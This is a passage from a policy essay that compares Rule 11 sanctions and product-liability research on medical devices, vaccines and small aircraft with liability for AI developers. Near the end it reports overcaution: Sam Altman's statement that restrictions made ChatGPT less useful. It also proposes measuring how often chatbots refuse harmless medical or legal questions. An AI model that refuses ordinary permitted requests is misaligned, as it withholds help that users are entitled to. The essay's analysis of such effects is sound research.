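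Willging found two of the punished arguments more persuasive than the others. In one case, a minority-owned subcontractor bid for work under a program reserving contracts for minority businesses, then agreed to do the work as an ordinary subcontractor for $208,000 less. When the main contractor later needed a minority firm to meet its obligations, the subcontractor sued for the difference, claiming a civil rights violation. The subcontractor's own managers testified that the contractor had acted for economic reasons and without racial hostility. The judge imposed $15,000 in fees and costs.

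The other argument came from a divorced mother who wanted to move her children to another county. Her former husband, a state legislator, had delayed the case under a law that gave legislators almost automatic postponements. She challenged the law in federal court and reluctantly included two state judges as defendants. The federal judge ordered $1,500 in sanctions, payable to the state judges, because her side had missed a decision requiring her to try the state courts first. The judge refused to award anything to the former husband.

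These examples give some reason for concern, because the mother had a serious grievance and a lawyer hearing about her case might remember the penalty and forget the missing precedent. But some judges were aware of the danger. After sanctioning a plaintiff and his lawyer over a claim about a police search, one judge withdrew the $6,000 award against the lawyer to avoid discouraging civil rights lawyers. The plaintiff still had to pay under a different law.

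The lawyers and the judges could both be right, because they were describing different cases. Judges and researchers saw only the claims that were filed, while lawyers also knew about those that weren't. Suppose a well-researched but novel claim has a 1% risk of a sanction, but the lawyer believes the risk is 10%. Using the dollar amounts from the first example in this section, the lawyer would gain $440 on average by filing, but expects to lose $100 and turns the client away. Because such claims are never filed, a researcher could read every sanction order in the country and find none that punished a sound argument.

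The survey questions also differed. Most cases apply settled law, so a lawyer could turn away a sound claim over an unpaid debt without affecting the law's development. Lawyers and judges may also disagree about which claims have merit. The evidence fits a rule that mainly discouraged weak cases, as the drafters intended, but also one that kept a fair number of good cases out of court. It counts against the harsher claim that judges routinely punished novel arguments, at least in the five districts.

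### The size of the penalty

The awards were usually modest, with district medians of $1,000 to $3,776. The Federal Judicial Center's files from the five districts contain 134 awards with a stated amount, ranging from $10 to $50,000. Twenty-nine were above $5,000, and eight of those were above $15,000.

Judges in these districts imposed 205 sanctions in 55,328 cases, or one for every 270 cases. The average award was about $4,000, which works out to roughly $15 per case filed, or perhaps $20 after allowing for cases that were still open, and that is too little to make any sensible lawyer turn down a typical client.

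The risk was much higher for weak or unusual claims, and the 10% in the worked example is meant for such a case. A sanction could also harm a lawyer's reputation and take many hours to fight. Even so, the awards alone can't easily explain why nearly a fifth of lawyers declined or discouraged a case. Lawyers may have based their view of the rule on published opinions, in which the average award was $22,838. With an award of that size, a 10% risk has an expected cost of $2,284, more than four times the $500 that the lawyer in the example expected to gain.

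If developers react the same way, a few famous verdicts could influence them more than hundreds of small settlements. Publishing reliable figures on ordinary AI claims would then reduce overdeterrence without weakening anyone's right to sue. It could also make some developers less careful if they learned they had been overestimating their risk.

### More careful inquiry

The rule also seems to have produced some of the care its drafters wanted. Among Hess's federal practitioners, 71% reported more thorough factual investigation and 63% reported more legal research. The figures for state practitioners were 49% and 45%. Even a rule that local state judges rarely enforced seems to have changed how almost half of the state practitioners prepared their cases, though lawyers may exaggerate their own diligence.

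Stephen Burbank, a law professor whom Hess quotes, warned that some of the additional research the rule prompted may not be justified, since so many cases settle. The research is worthwhile if it keeps bad claims out of court or improves good ones. Only 38% of the federal practitioners thought the rule had reduced the number of frivolous suits, defenses or motions, and the other 62% saw no effect. Some of the extra work was probably wasted, like the extensive testing of the translation tool.

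Of the judges surveyed by the Federal Judicial Center, 53% rated the rule moderately or very effective at deterring groundless factual claims in complaints, but only 29% said the same about groundless denials by defendants. Most (81%) thought its overall effect on litigation was positive. The answers of both judges and lawyers suggest that the rule deterred some groundless filings, though it is uncertain how many good ones it also deterred. Hoffman therefore goes too far in concluding that the rule failed to deter groundless litigation. Hoffman also calls it one of the most ill-advised procedural experiments ever tried.

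However, judges had better tools for controlling groundless litigation. When asked, 51% called prompt rulings on motions to dismiss very effective, compared with 23% for Rule 11 sanctions. A prompt dismissal ends a bad claim without threatening the lawyer, so it should discourage fewer good claims. For AI, a comparable tool might be a quick ruling on whether a developer owed any duty to the person suing, which would spare careful developers much of the expense of a weak claim.

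### Measuring the same effects in AI companies

The sanctions surveys suggest that researchers studying AI liability should ask separately about withheld products, removed features and abandoned markets, since a combined figure would be as hard to interpret as the 18.3%. They should also count decisions as well as companies, and ask how many products each company considered. For every withheld product, they would need to know who would have used it, whether a competitor offered something similar, and what harm the company feared, because the law intends liability to make companies cancel dangerous products.

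Removed features are easier to study than declined cases because outsiders can observe many of them. A researcher could send a chatbot the same thousand harmless questions about medicine or law every month and record how often it refuses before and after a liability law takes effect. Nobody could have tested lawyers this way in 1985. The researcher should also include dangerous requests, since a rise in refusals is welcome if it is confined to those.

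Researchers can also see when a company abandons a market, but usually not why. A company that keeps a product out of one country may be worried about lawsuits, privacy rules or the cost of translation. Comparing several of the company's products would help, because a liability law should mainly affect those that can injure people. Researchers should also ask deployers about products they have stopped using, since patients lose access to a translation tool whether a hospital switches it off or the developer never releases it.

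Safety work has to be measured by its results. A company can reduce its liability by fixing faults, but also by adding disclaimers or paying consultants to document its testing. Figures for safety spending would include all of these. Better evidence would be the number of faults found in testing, the number fixed before release, and the injuries per user afterwards.

Researchers should ask companies how likely they think a lawsuit is and how much they expect it to cost, then compare the answers with actual claims and insurance premiums. Nobody collected such estimates from lawyers under the 1983 rule. Those estimates would have let researchers distinguish lawyers who faced a real risk from those who had only heard about a few large sanctions.

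## What product liability has done to innovation

Economists have measured some of these effects in other industries, especially medical devices. Device makers resemble AI developers more than lawyers do, because they sell the same design to many people and can release a safer version after a lawsuit. A lawyer can only drop a weak claim or research it better.

### Research spending across industries

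In the mid-1980s, the price of liability insurance rose sharply for American companies. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) related liability costs to research intensity, the share of sales that a company spends on research and development, using data on large manufacturers from those years. They estimated that, at the average level of liability costs, liability raised research intensity by 15%, so a company that would otherwise have spent 4% of its sales on research would have spent 4.6%. The effect was positive at low and moderate liability costs but negative at very high ones. It was also stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which makes sense if companies were responding to suits over defective designs.

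The comparison is between companies, so cause and effect could run the other way. A company that does a lot of research launches more new products, which may attract more suits. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer*, Viscusi points out that industries with high patent rates had high liability costs relative to sales, and he takes this as a sign that courts dislike novelty. Galasso and Luo, economists who study liability and medical devices, cite the same 1993 results as evidence that liability encourages research on average. The two readings are compatible because Galasso and Luo describe the average company, while Viscusi worries about companies with extreme liability costs.

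An experiment gives some support to the idea that courts are harder on new products. Viscusi asked state judges which of two drugs a company should sell for use in medical scans. The old drug was known to kill one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new drug was lower, at one in 150,000, but the true figure could have been anywhere from zero to one in 50,000. Most of the judges (57%) preferred the old drug, explaining that companies get less blame for familiar hazards. An AI system that made fewer but less familiar mistakes than the method it replaced could face the same problem.

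### Malpractice caps and safer devices

Changes in state law allow a better test of cause and effect. Many states have capped the damages that patients can recover for pain and suffering and other non-financial harms. In *Tort Reform and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2016) compared medical-instrument patents across states and years from 1985 to 2005. Inventors filed about 14% fewer of these patents where a cap was in force, and most of the decline came more than five years after the reform. Patents on non-medical measuring instruments, which malpractice law should not affect, did not change.

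If liability simply discouraged innovation, a cap should have increased patenting. Galasso and Luo's explanation is that doctors choose some devices in order to avoid being sued. In their model, a doctor's gain from using a device is

b − rc

where b is the benefit to the patient, r the chance of a bad outcome and c the average cost to the doctor of a bad outcome, including stress and lost time. Suppose that a surgeon can choose between two devices, and that a damages cap reduces c from $50,000 to $20,000:

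| Device | Benefit to patient | Chance of bad outcome | Surgeon's gain without a cap | Surgeon's gain with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier | $10,000 | 5% | $7,500 | $9,000 |
| Safer | $9,000 | 2% | $8,000 | $8,600 |

The surgeon prefers the safer device when there is no cap and the riskier one when there is. The cap therefore destroys the market for a new device if it is the safer of the two and creates one if it is the riskier. The patent figures suggest that the new device was more often the safer one, particularly in surgery and orthopedics, where doctors face many claims. Caps had little effect on dental and optical patents. They also had no measurable effect on the most heavily cited fifth of patents, so they don't seem to have prevented many breakthroughs.

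More patents on safer devices do not necessarily lead to fewer injuries. Viscusi cites a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, who compared states and estimated that tort reforms led to 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, excluding motor vehicle deaths, from 1981 to 2000. States that limit liability may differ from other states in many ways, so neither study establishes how the caps affected patients.

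The patent results suggest that deployers' liability matters to AI developers. A hospital that patients can sue over a mistranslated dose has a reason to pay more for an accurate translation tool. The AI LEAD Act would let many deployers out of claims under the bill, which could weaken demand for safer systems while giving developers a direct reason to build them.

### When suppliers left the implant market

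In the 1980s a company called Vitek made the leading artificial jaw joint in the United States. Each joint contained about five cents' worth of raw material from the chemical company DuPont, which earned a few thousand dollars in total from these sales. The joints began to break up inside patients, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Then 1,605 recipients and spouses brought 651 lawsuits against DuPont. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

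DuPont stopped supplying makers of permanent implants, and several other large companies did the same. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of those still willing to sell demanded that customers cover the suppliers' legal costs and prove they had enough insurance. Companies that made heart valves and pacemakers rather than jaw joints also had to stockpile materials or look for substitutes.

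Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation*, explain the suppliers' decision with a simple model. A supplier sells a material that costs almost nothing to produce. Prices are scaled so that the keenest implant maker would pay 1, and the quantity sold at a price p is 1 − p. If each sale carries an expected liability cost l, the supplier's profit is

(p − l)(1 − p)

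which is highest at p = (1 + l)/2. As liability rises, the supplier raises its price by half the increase and sells less. Once l reaches 1, no customer would pay enough to cover the risk, and the supplier leaves. DuPont had good reason to think it was past that point, and leaving cost it very little because it sold the same materials to much larger industries.

Galasso and Luo measured the harm to innovation by comparing patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They excluded jaw joints and silicone breast implants, which were the subject of most of the litigation. Before 1990, implant categories averaged 0.52 fewer patents a year than the other categories. From 1990 on, the other categories averaged 2.06, so implants would have averaged 1.54 if the gap had stayed the same. They averaged 0.56 fewer than that, a fall of 36%. Patenting fell for inventions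 of all levels of value, at both small and large companies. Applications to sell new high-risk implants also fell.

American companies' implant patents fell even relative to those of foreign companies, which sold in the same market but could buy from suppliers outside the United States. This is good evidence that the shortage of materials caused much of the decline, because patients' fear of implants or implant makers' fear of being sued should have affected foreign companies too. The suppliers' own research was unaffected, because their other customers still wanted better materials.

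Congress responded in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects suppliers of implant materials and parts as long as they don't help to design or make the implant and what they supply isn't itself defective. Four or five years later, implant patenting had returned to its old position relative to other devices. It didn't surge to make up for the lost decade, so the missing inventions were probably lost and not just delayed. It is uncertain how much of the recovery was due to the Act, since implant makers had meanwhile found other materials and offered suppliers better protection. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices would have been worth between $4.1 billion and $11.9 billion a year, but they don't fully subtract the injuries those devices might have caused.

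Galasso and Luo mention AI as an industry where the same thing could happen, because large suppliers sell general-purpose inputs to many small companies. Suppose a startup pays an AI developer $2,000 a year for access to a model and uses it to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations. If a patient dies and the startup goes bankrupt, the family will seek compensation from the developer. The developer could avoid this risk by banning medical uses in its terms, and would lose $2,000 a year in revenue. But an AI developer can improve its model's knowledge of drugs and sell the improvement to all its customers, whereas DuPont had no practical way to make another company's jaw implant safer. The developer therefore has more reason to stay in the market than DuPont did.

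### Lawsuits against device makers

Lawsuits against device makers had narrower effects. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. They studied mass litigation, in which one federal judge manages the early stages of hundreds or thousands of similar suits. Sixteen of the companies faced a total of about 215,000 suits, nearly all in 28 of the 2,089 product categories.

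While a case was active, the defendant became about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in that category. Its chance of applying in a typical year fell from 37% to about 22%. Other companies selling the same kind of device cut back about half as much. But the defendants didn't cut back in neighboring categories, and their patenting didn't slow down. Applications recovered starting around the second year after the litigation ended.

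This is reassuring, but the average case lasted seven years, which is a long time for patients to wait for a better device. The lawsuits themselves may cause part of the delay, because a redesign can look like an admission that the original was defective. States differ on whether lawyers may use a redesign as evidence. California, where dozens of families are suing OpenAI, has allowed it in strict liability cases since *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). A chatbot developer can't stop updating its product for seven years, but its lawyers might advise against explaining why it made a particular change.

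The defendants also patented more safety-related inventions during litigation, and for products launched during and after it, a smaller share of problem reports involved injury or death. That smaller share is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody knows how often doctors used each device, and doctors may have avoided litigated products for their sickest patients.

Sued product lines may have been in trouble anyway. To isolate the effect of litigation, Galasso and Luo compared two kinds of problem reports. From 1999 to 2019, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let some manufacturers report problems to a database that it didn't publish, which received 5.8 million reports. Only the public reports led to more lawsuits. Using this difference, Galasso and Luo found an even larger fall in new products. A similar test also confirmed the decline, using *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a 2008 U.S.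 Supreme Court decision that shielded devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review from many state-law claims. Public databases of AI incidents would presumably help lawyers find cases too.

### Vaccines and small aircraft

Congress twice limited liability for an industry that seemed close to collapse, in less than a decade. In the early 1980s, parents began to sue over brain damage that they blamed on the whooping cough component of a combined childhood vaccine. Manufacturers left the market, and the country nearly had to rely on a single supplier. A dose that had cost well under a dollar in 1980 cost more than $11 by 1986, mostly because of liability. A price increase is useful if it reflects a product's risk, but Polinsky and Shavell (2010) point out that litigation costs can push prices too high and discourage people from buying. People who forgo vaccines can also spread disease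 to others.

American makers of small aircraft delivered about 17,800 planes in 1978 and 928 in 1994. Cessna, one of the largest, stopped making small piston-engine planes in 1986. Viscusi reports that liability insurance had reached about $100,000 per plane and that manufacturers faced suits in 90% of crashes, although pilot error played a part in 85%.

The two laws treated injured people very differently:

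| | Childhood vaccines (1986) | Small aircraft (1994) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on suits | Injured people must first apply to a federal compensation program | No suits against manufacturers over planes or parts more than 18 years old |
| Compensation | A fund pays without proof of fault or defect | No replacement fund; victims can still sue pilots, mechanics and others |
| Source of the money | A tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease prevented | Whoever remains liable |
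| Exceptions | Most small claims, and suits after leaving the program, though not over design | People on the ground, patients on medical flights, and manufacturers that misled regulators |

Vaccine makers stayed in business, and research increased. Amy Finkelstein, whose 2004 study Galasso and Luo summarize, found 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new vaccines after three policy changes that made existing vaccines more profitable. One was the compensation program. The other two, a recommendation to vaccinate infants against hepatitis B and Medicare coverage of flu shots, increased demand, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of limiting liability. Several childhood vaccines still ran short in 2001 and 2002.

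Reduced liability did not stop manufacturers from improving safety. During the 1990s they introduced a whooping cough vaccine that caused fewer fevers and other reactions, though its protection wears off sooner. Japan had used this type since 1981, and the US government helped fund its testing, so the liability law may have had little to do with its introduction. The original vaccine may also have been less dangerous than plaintiffs claimed. In 2006, researchers led by Samuel Berkovic tested 14 patients whose brain damage doctors had attributed to vaccination, and found that 11 had mutations in a gene linked to severe childhood epilepsy.

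By 2025 the program had paid out more than $5 billion. It normally pays claimants' lawyers even when they lose, if they brought the claim in good faith and on a reasonable basis. A lawyer with a doubtful claim therefore risks much less than under the 1983 rule. But many claimants have found the process slow and adversarial, and the $250,000 limit on damages for pain and suffering has not risen with inflation since 1986.

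The aircraft law is harder to judge. Cessna resumed making small planes, and the industry delivered about 2,800 aircraft in 2000, three times as many as in 1994 but less than a sixth of the 1978 figure. Supporters credit the law for the recovery. Skeptics reply that expensive fuel, a glut of used planes and the end of training subsidies for veterans had contributed to the collapse, and that the recovery coincided with an economic boom. With no similar industry for comparison, it's difficult to say how much of the collapse or the recovery was due to liability.

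The age limit did allow a test of how liability affects safety. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) compared planes before and after they turned 18, and found that accidents became less likely once owners could no longer sue the manufacturer. Owners and pilots seem to have taken more care. The result is relevant to an AI agent whose deployer can install an alarm or check its work, but much less so to a chatbot used by a 14-year-old. The law was also a considerable loss for crash victims, because manufacturers had built most of the fleet by the early 1980s, and within a few years most small planes were too old for victims to sue the manufacturer.

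### Early responses from insurers and AI companies

Insurers have begun to separate the AI risks they will cover from those they won't. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for much of the American insurance industry, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to businesses' general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, had already drafted a broader exclusion for almost any use of AI, to be added to some professional and management policies. In 2025, a startup called Armilla and several insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that pays for losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did in testing.

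These decisions suggest that insurers are more comfortable with errors they can measure than with open-ended liability. A company whose policy has an exclusion still owes the same amount after an accident, but has to pay all of it itself. A large bank can absorb that risk, while a small clinic might give up the tool. A startup might struggle to buy access to a model if developers demanded proof of insurance, as the remaining suppliers of implant materials did in the 1990s.

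AI companies have also changed their products after lawsuits. Character.AI, the role-playing app in the *Garcia* case, stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, about a year after Megan Garcia sued. OpenAI mainly tried to make ChatGPT safer rather than withdraw it from a group of users. It added parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued.

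There are also signs of overcaution. In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that restrictions meant to protect people with mental health problems had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many others, and promised to relax them. But OpenAI didn't pull back from sensitive subjects generally. In January 2026 it announced ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records. The device makers had similarly cut back in the categories where they faced suits but not in neighboring ones.

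These changes can't all be attributed to liability, because regulators were investigating chatbot companies at the same time, parents testified in the Senate, and California passed a law on companion chatbots. Nobody has yet published a comparison like the one Galasso and Luo made for implants. Economic theory doesn't settle the question either. In a 2022 model of smart products by Herbert Dawid and Gerd Muehlheusser, which Galasso and Luo describe, stringent liability delays a product's launch. This reduces sales and can leave the company with less reason to invest in safety. The effect is most worrying for products such as self-driving cars, whose developers need experience on the road to make them safer.

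### Safer products or no products

Companies don't always withdraw a product when its legal bills are large, and they have withdrawn some products when the bills were modest. G. D. Searle spent $1.5 million in one year defending its contraceptive device, the Copper-7, against four lawsuits. It won all four, but annual sales were only $11 million, and Viscusi reports that it discontinued the device. Viscusi, Moore and Albright report in *A Statistical Profile of Pharmaceutical Industry Liability, 1976-1989* that the legal costs of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, approached its annual sales before the manufacturer had lost a case. The company withdrew the drug in 1983. The plaintiffs had alleged that it caused birth defects, but later research did not show this, and the same combination of ingredients returned to American pharmacies in 2013.

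A safer design would not have helped the maker of Bendectin if the drug wasn't causing the injuries. DuPont was in a similar position because the lawsuits against it depended on what Vitek had done with the material. Liability encourages safety research when a company expects a safer product to bring fewer or cheaper claims and the product earns enough to pay for the research. If suits arrive regardless of what the company does, its only reliable protection is to withdraw the product, which it will do quickly if the product earns little.

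Lawyers under the 1983 rule had a similar choice between researching a claim further and turning the client away. The better option depended on how much the research would protect them from sanctions. Fear also spread well beyond the people who faced penalties. Suppliers refused to sell material for heart valves because of lawsuits over artificial jaw joints, and lawyers in Washington's state courts gave up claims even though those courts rarely imposed sanctions.

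The comparison is weaker for companies with valuable products. Device makers kept inventing during litigation and returned to the market afterwards, and OpenAI has strong reasons to keep improving ChatGPT. The Rule 11 pattern is more likely among small companies that build specialized tools on other companies' models, and among developers who give their models away. Many of their products earn too little to justify the cost of even one lawsuit, and some of those products would be very useful to the people who lose them.

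## Uneven enforcement across judges, courts and parties

A penalty for carelessness encourages care only if courts can tell careful people from careless ones. Critics of the 1983 rule said that courts often couldn't, and that sanctions depended on the judge, the district and which side the lawyer represented. The evidence is strong for judges, weaker for districts and mixed for parties.

### Judges reading the same facts

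In the Arizona case files that the Federal Judicial Center examined, one judge imposed sanctions in none of their Rule 11 rulings, another in 11%, and a third in 57%. These samples are small, with between 8 and 32 motions per judge, so 57% could mean as few as four rulings out of seven. But in Arizona, northern Georgia and eastern Michigan, the judges differed by more than chance would normally explain.

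The files don't show why. Some judges may have had worse lawyers before them. Lawyers may also have filed more sanctions motions with judges they thought receptive. And judges who dismissed bad claims early may have left opponents with too few expenses to recover to make filing one worthwhile.

Kassin avoided these problems by giving judges identical cases on paper. The facts clearly mattered, since the share of judges who would have awarded fees ranged from 11% for a racketeering claim to 86% for a trademark claim. But most cases divided the judges. In one, a sheriff's deputy had sued after being dismissed without a hearing. Of the 32 judges who read it, 12 thought the lawsuit violated the rule willfully, 9 thought it violated the rule but not willfully, and 11 saw no violation.

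If a share p of judges would award fees in a case, the chance that two judges picked at random disagree about it is

2p(1 − p)

The average disagreement rate across Kassin's ten cases is about 40%, compared with 50% if judges decided by coin toss. Judges would surely agree more often about routine filings, but lawyers have little need to predict how a judge will view those.

Kassin found no significant differences by region or by years on the bench, but judges' views on the purpose of sanctions did seem to matter. Among those who considered compensation the main purpose, 61% would have awarded fees, compared with 49% of those who put deterrence first, as the drafters had, and 35% of those who put punishment first. This makes sense because a judge who wants to compensate the opponent needs to find only a violation and the resulting expenses, while one who wants to punish will look for someone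 to blame. The judges also didn't realize how much they disagreed, and tended to assume that their colleagues would rule as they had.

Many of the judges didn't apply the mandatory part of the rule either. Seventy-six judges thought the lawyer had broken the rule, but not willfully. Thirty of them refused to award fees, and 26 of those 30 imposed no other sanction, although the rule required one. The rule was only about two years old, so some judges may not have adjusted to it yet. But the Federal Judicial Center later pointed out that a judge who disliked sanctions could simply never find a violation, and time wouldn't fix that problem. Because the rule said "shall", judges had to sanction any violation they found, but they still decided whether an inquiry had been reasonable.

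Some of the Center's evidence is more reassuring. Judges who thought groundless litigation was a bigger problem in their district reported imposing more sanctions, so they may have been responding to real differences in what lawyers filed. In the five districts, parties asked judges to reconsider 55 rulings, and the judges reversed three. Trial judges also reviewed 17 decisions by the magistrate judges who assist them and reversed one. These low reversal rates are weak evidence of consistency, because a judge reviewing a decision starts with an answer and needs a reason to change it, whereas Kassin's judges had to find the answer themselves.

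### From one district to another

In the 1991 survey that Kritzer and Zemans analyzed, the share of lawyers who had worked on a case with a sanction in the previous year ranged from 3.7% in Montana to 11.5% in northern Illinois, which includes Chicago. The average was 10.0% in districts dominated by a very large city, 6.5% in other urban districts and 6.2% in mostly rural ones.

One possible explanation is local legal culture, the habits that lawyers and judges in each place develop. Such habits would be hard to change by rewriting a rule. Kritzer and Zemans tested the idea with a statistical model of each lawyer's odds of encountering a sanction. Once the model accounted for the type of district, the region and the lawyer's practice, the remaining differences between districts were small enough to be due to chance. Chicago lawyers' greater exposure to sanctions seems to have come mostly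 from practicing in a big city, and Kritzer and Zemans concluded that local culture played at most a minor part.

That finding is about what caused the differences, and it doesn't make them harmless. The Chicago lawyer was still three times as likely as the Montana lawyer to have been in a case with a sanction. The test also had little statistical power, because only about 186 of the lawyers had been in such a case. The model put the odds in Arizona at roughly a third of what the district's region and type would predict, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. District averages also hide differences between judges. Arizona's lawyers reported one of the lowest rates in the survey, 4.1%, though one judge there had been imposing sanctions in more than half of the rulings.

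Appeals courts also disagreed about what warning a lawyer needed before a penalty. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, held in one case about a similar rule for appeals that the text of the rule was enough. The Ninth Circuit, which covers Arizona, California and other western states, required specific notice in advance. Willging found that lawyers in the Seventh Circuit complained bitterly that the court was unpredictable. One lawyer trusted a trial judge not to punish a straightforward challenge to an old precedent but did not trust the appeals court to do the same, and turned down such a case partly for that reason.

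Lawyers can respond to differences between courts by choosing where to sue. Comments from experienced lawyers in Willging's interviews suggest that some took their stronger cases to federal court and their more doubtful ones to state court, where they thought judges were less likely to impose sanctions. For those lawyers, the federal rule moved weak claims to state court without preventing them from being filed.

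### Plaintiffs and defendants

The clearest imbalance in the Federal Judicial Center's files is between the two sides of a lawsuit:

| District | Imposition rate, plaintiff's side | Imposition rate, defendant's side | Sanctions on plaintiff's side | Sanctions on defendant's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 35% | 5% | 35 | 3 |
| District of Columbia | 27% | 12% | 17 | 5 |
| Northern Georgia | 34% | 7% | 34 | 4 |
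| Eastern Michigan | 35% | 22% | 33 | 8 |
| Western Texas | 36% | 23% | 34 | 21 |

Altogether, judges sanctioned the plaintiff's side 153 times and the defendant's side 41 times. The difference in rates is statistically significant everywhere except eastern Michigan. Hoffman finds results this lopsided very hard to defend.

The difference has some innocent explanations. A plaintiff chooses whether to sue, whom to sue and what to claim, often after months of preparation. A defendant usually had 20 days to answer and could deny an allegation for lack of information. A groundless complaint also forces the other side to pay for an entire lawsuit, while a groundless denial may add little to the cost, so a defendant has more to recover. Depending on the district, 34% to 54% of sanctions requests mainly targeted the complaint, and only 4% or 5% targeted the answer. Habit may also have contributed.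 One judge told the Center that lawyers weren't objecting enough when defendants denied everything.

Most of this explains why plaintiffs faced more requests, but not why judges granted a larger share of them. If defendants' lawyers were adding a sanctions request to every motion to dismiss, as many people complained, the extra requests should have been weak and the imposition rate against plaintiffs should have been lower. Perhaps plaintiffs' violations were easier to see, since a judge who has just dismissed a complaint has already found something wrong with it. Or perhaps judges expected more of plaintiffs. To find out, someone would have had to read both sides' filings and judge their merits.

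In published opinions, courts considered sanctions against plaintiffs far more often than against defendants, but they found violations at closer rates than Hoffman suggests. Hoffman cites Georgene Vairo's count of 680 published cases, in which plaintiffs violated the rule in 46.9% and defendants in 10.9%. These figures must be shares of all 680 cases, because they add up to 57.8%, the overall share of cases with a violation. Plaintiffs were the target in 536 cases. Courts therefore found violations in about 60% of the cases against plaintiffs and, if the other 144 cases all concerned defendants, in about 51% of the cases against defendants.

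The committee that wrote the rule eventually accepted that it tended to affect plaintiffs "more frequently and severely than defendants", but also thought critics had often exaggerated the rule's faults.

### The civil rights dispute

Critics worried most about people suing over discrimination or abuse by officials. Their best-known statistic comes from the law professor Melissa Nelken. Civil rights cases made up 7.6% of federal civil filings from 1983 to 1985 but 22.3% of published Rule 11 decisions. (Hoffman wrongly presents the 22% as how often civil rights plaintiffs faced a sanctions motion.)

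Willging objected that total filings are a poor basis for comparison. In the year to June 1985, about 28% of new federal cases were of types made up mainly of routine government claims, such as suits to collect unpaid student loans. Most of these ended without any action by a judge, usually because the debtor never responded, and nobody asks for sanctions in such cases. A job discrimination case takes a judge 81 times as much work as a student loan case, by the Federal Judicial Center's measure.

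The objection is fair, but it doesn't resolve the problem. Leaving out the routine cases would raise the civil rights share of filings only from 7.6% to about 10.6%, still less than half of 22.3%. Willging's other point is harder to answer. Nobody knew how many civil rights or contract cases were frivolous, so nobody could say what share of the sanctions each group should have received.

The case files are better evidence than published opinions:

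| District | Civil rights cases with Rule 11 activity | Contract cases with Rule 11 activity | Imposition rate, civil rights plaintiffs with lawyers | Imposition rate, all other parties and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 6.9% | 3.4% | 7% | 28% |
| District of Columbia | 3.6% | 3.5% | 12% | 22% |
| Northern Georgia | 5.6% | 2.6% | 17% | 28% |
| Eastern Michigan | 6.3% | 2.4% | 26% | 32% |
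| Western Texas | 6.7% | 3.4% | 23% | 33% |

In four of the five districts, a civil rights case was between 2.0 and 2.6 times as likely as a contract case to involve Rule 11. But judges were no more likely than usual to impose a sanction when the target was a represented civil rights plaintiff or the plaintiff's lawyer, and in some districts they were clearly less likely to. Together, these findings suggest that defendants in civil rights cases filed some rather weak motions. Plaintiffs' lawyers usually defeated them, but had to spend time doing so, often for clients who couldn't pay.

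The same files help explain Tobias's 1992 claim that in many districts civil rights plaintiffs were nearly three times as likely to be sanctioned as other litigants. Multiplying the share of civil rights cases with Rule 11 activity by the imposition rate in those cases gives a rough chance that a case will produce a sanction. By this calculation, a civil rights case was between about two and nearly four times as likely as a contract case to produce one. But this includes sanctions against defendants and against people without lawyers, who together accounted for 31 of the 57 sanctions in civil rights cases. Civil rights cases did attract more sanctions, as Tobias wrote, but the Center was also right that judges didn't treat civil rights lawyers more harshly when ruling on a motion.

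Timing may also account for some of the disagreement. In *Rule 11 and Civil Rights Litigation*, Tobias (1989) concluded that the rule's costs in civil rights cases exceeded its benefits and favored enforcing it far less, amending it or repealing it. Two years later, in *Rule 11 Recalibrated*, Tobias (1991) saw signs that judges were applying the rule better, though it was unclear how widely. The Center's files begin in 1987 at the earliest, so they may not cover the worst period.

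### Evidence held by the opponent

Tobias also argued that the same duty to investigate can be much harder for some people to meet than for others. Someone suing over a broken contract usually has the contract, but someone suing an employer for discrimination may need pay records and personnel files that only the employer has. The 1983 rule required lawyers to investigate before filing a complaint, but plaintiffs cannot demand such documents until after filing, in *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence.

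Hoffman's example of the problem is *Johnson v. United States* (1986), a suit against the government over a sexual assault on a child by one of its employees. The appeals court majority faulted the complaint for not alleging earlier offenses or warning signs that the man's supervisors should have noticed. Judge George Pratt replied in dissent that any such information would be in the man's personnel file, which the government held and an outsider could not normally see. Pratt called this a "Catch 22" because the family needed information to sue that it could get only by suing.

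In principle, the 1983 rule made allowance for cases where the other side had the evidence, because it required only an inquiry that was reasonable in the circumstances. Most sanctions in the five districts' civil rights cases were for poor legal research, so judges there seem to have seldom punished people for failing to obtain facts that were out of reach. But some lawyers didn't want to take the risk. One told Willging they had become reluctant to take cases that need a lot of discovery, such as those that depend on employment statistics. The drafting committee later acknowledged that the rule had occasionally made things difficult for parties who needed discovery to support their claims.

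Differences in clients' wealth made the inequality worse. In six of the cases Willging studied, at least one lawyer said the sanction had been paid with the client's money. A corporation can easily reimburse its lawyer for a $5,000 penalty, but a client on welfare can't, so the lawyer who takes the poorer client bears more of the risk. For this reason, a Chicago lawyer declined to appeal a novel claim about employee benefits. Willging recommended that judges avoid sanctioning poor clients' lawyers in marginal cases unless the lawyer was clearly at fault.

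### Judging a decision by its outcome

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*. The rule's drafters had warned judges against it, but the usual procedure made it more likely, because judges often considered sanctions while or just after deciding that a claim had no merit.

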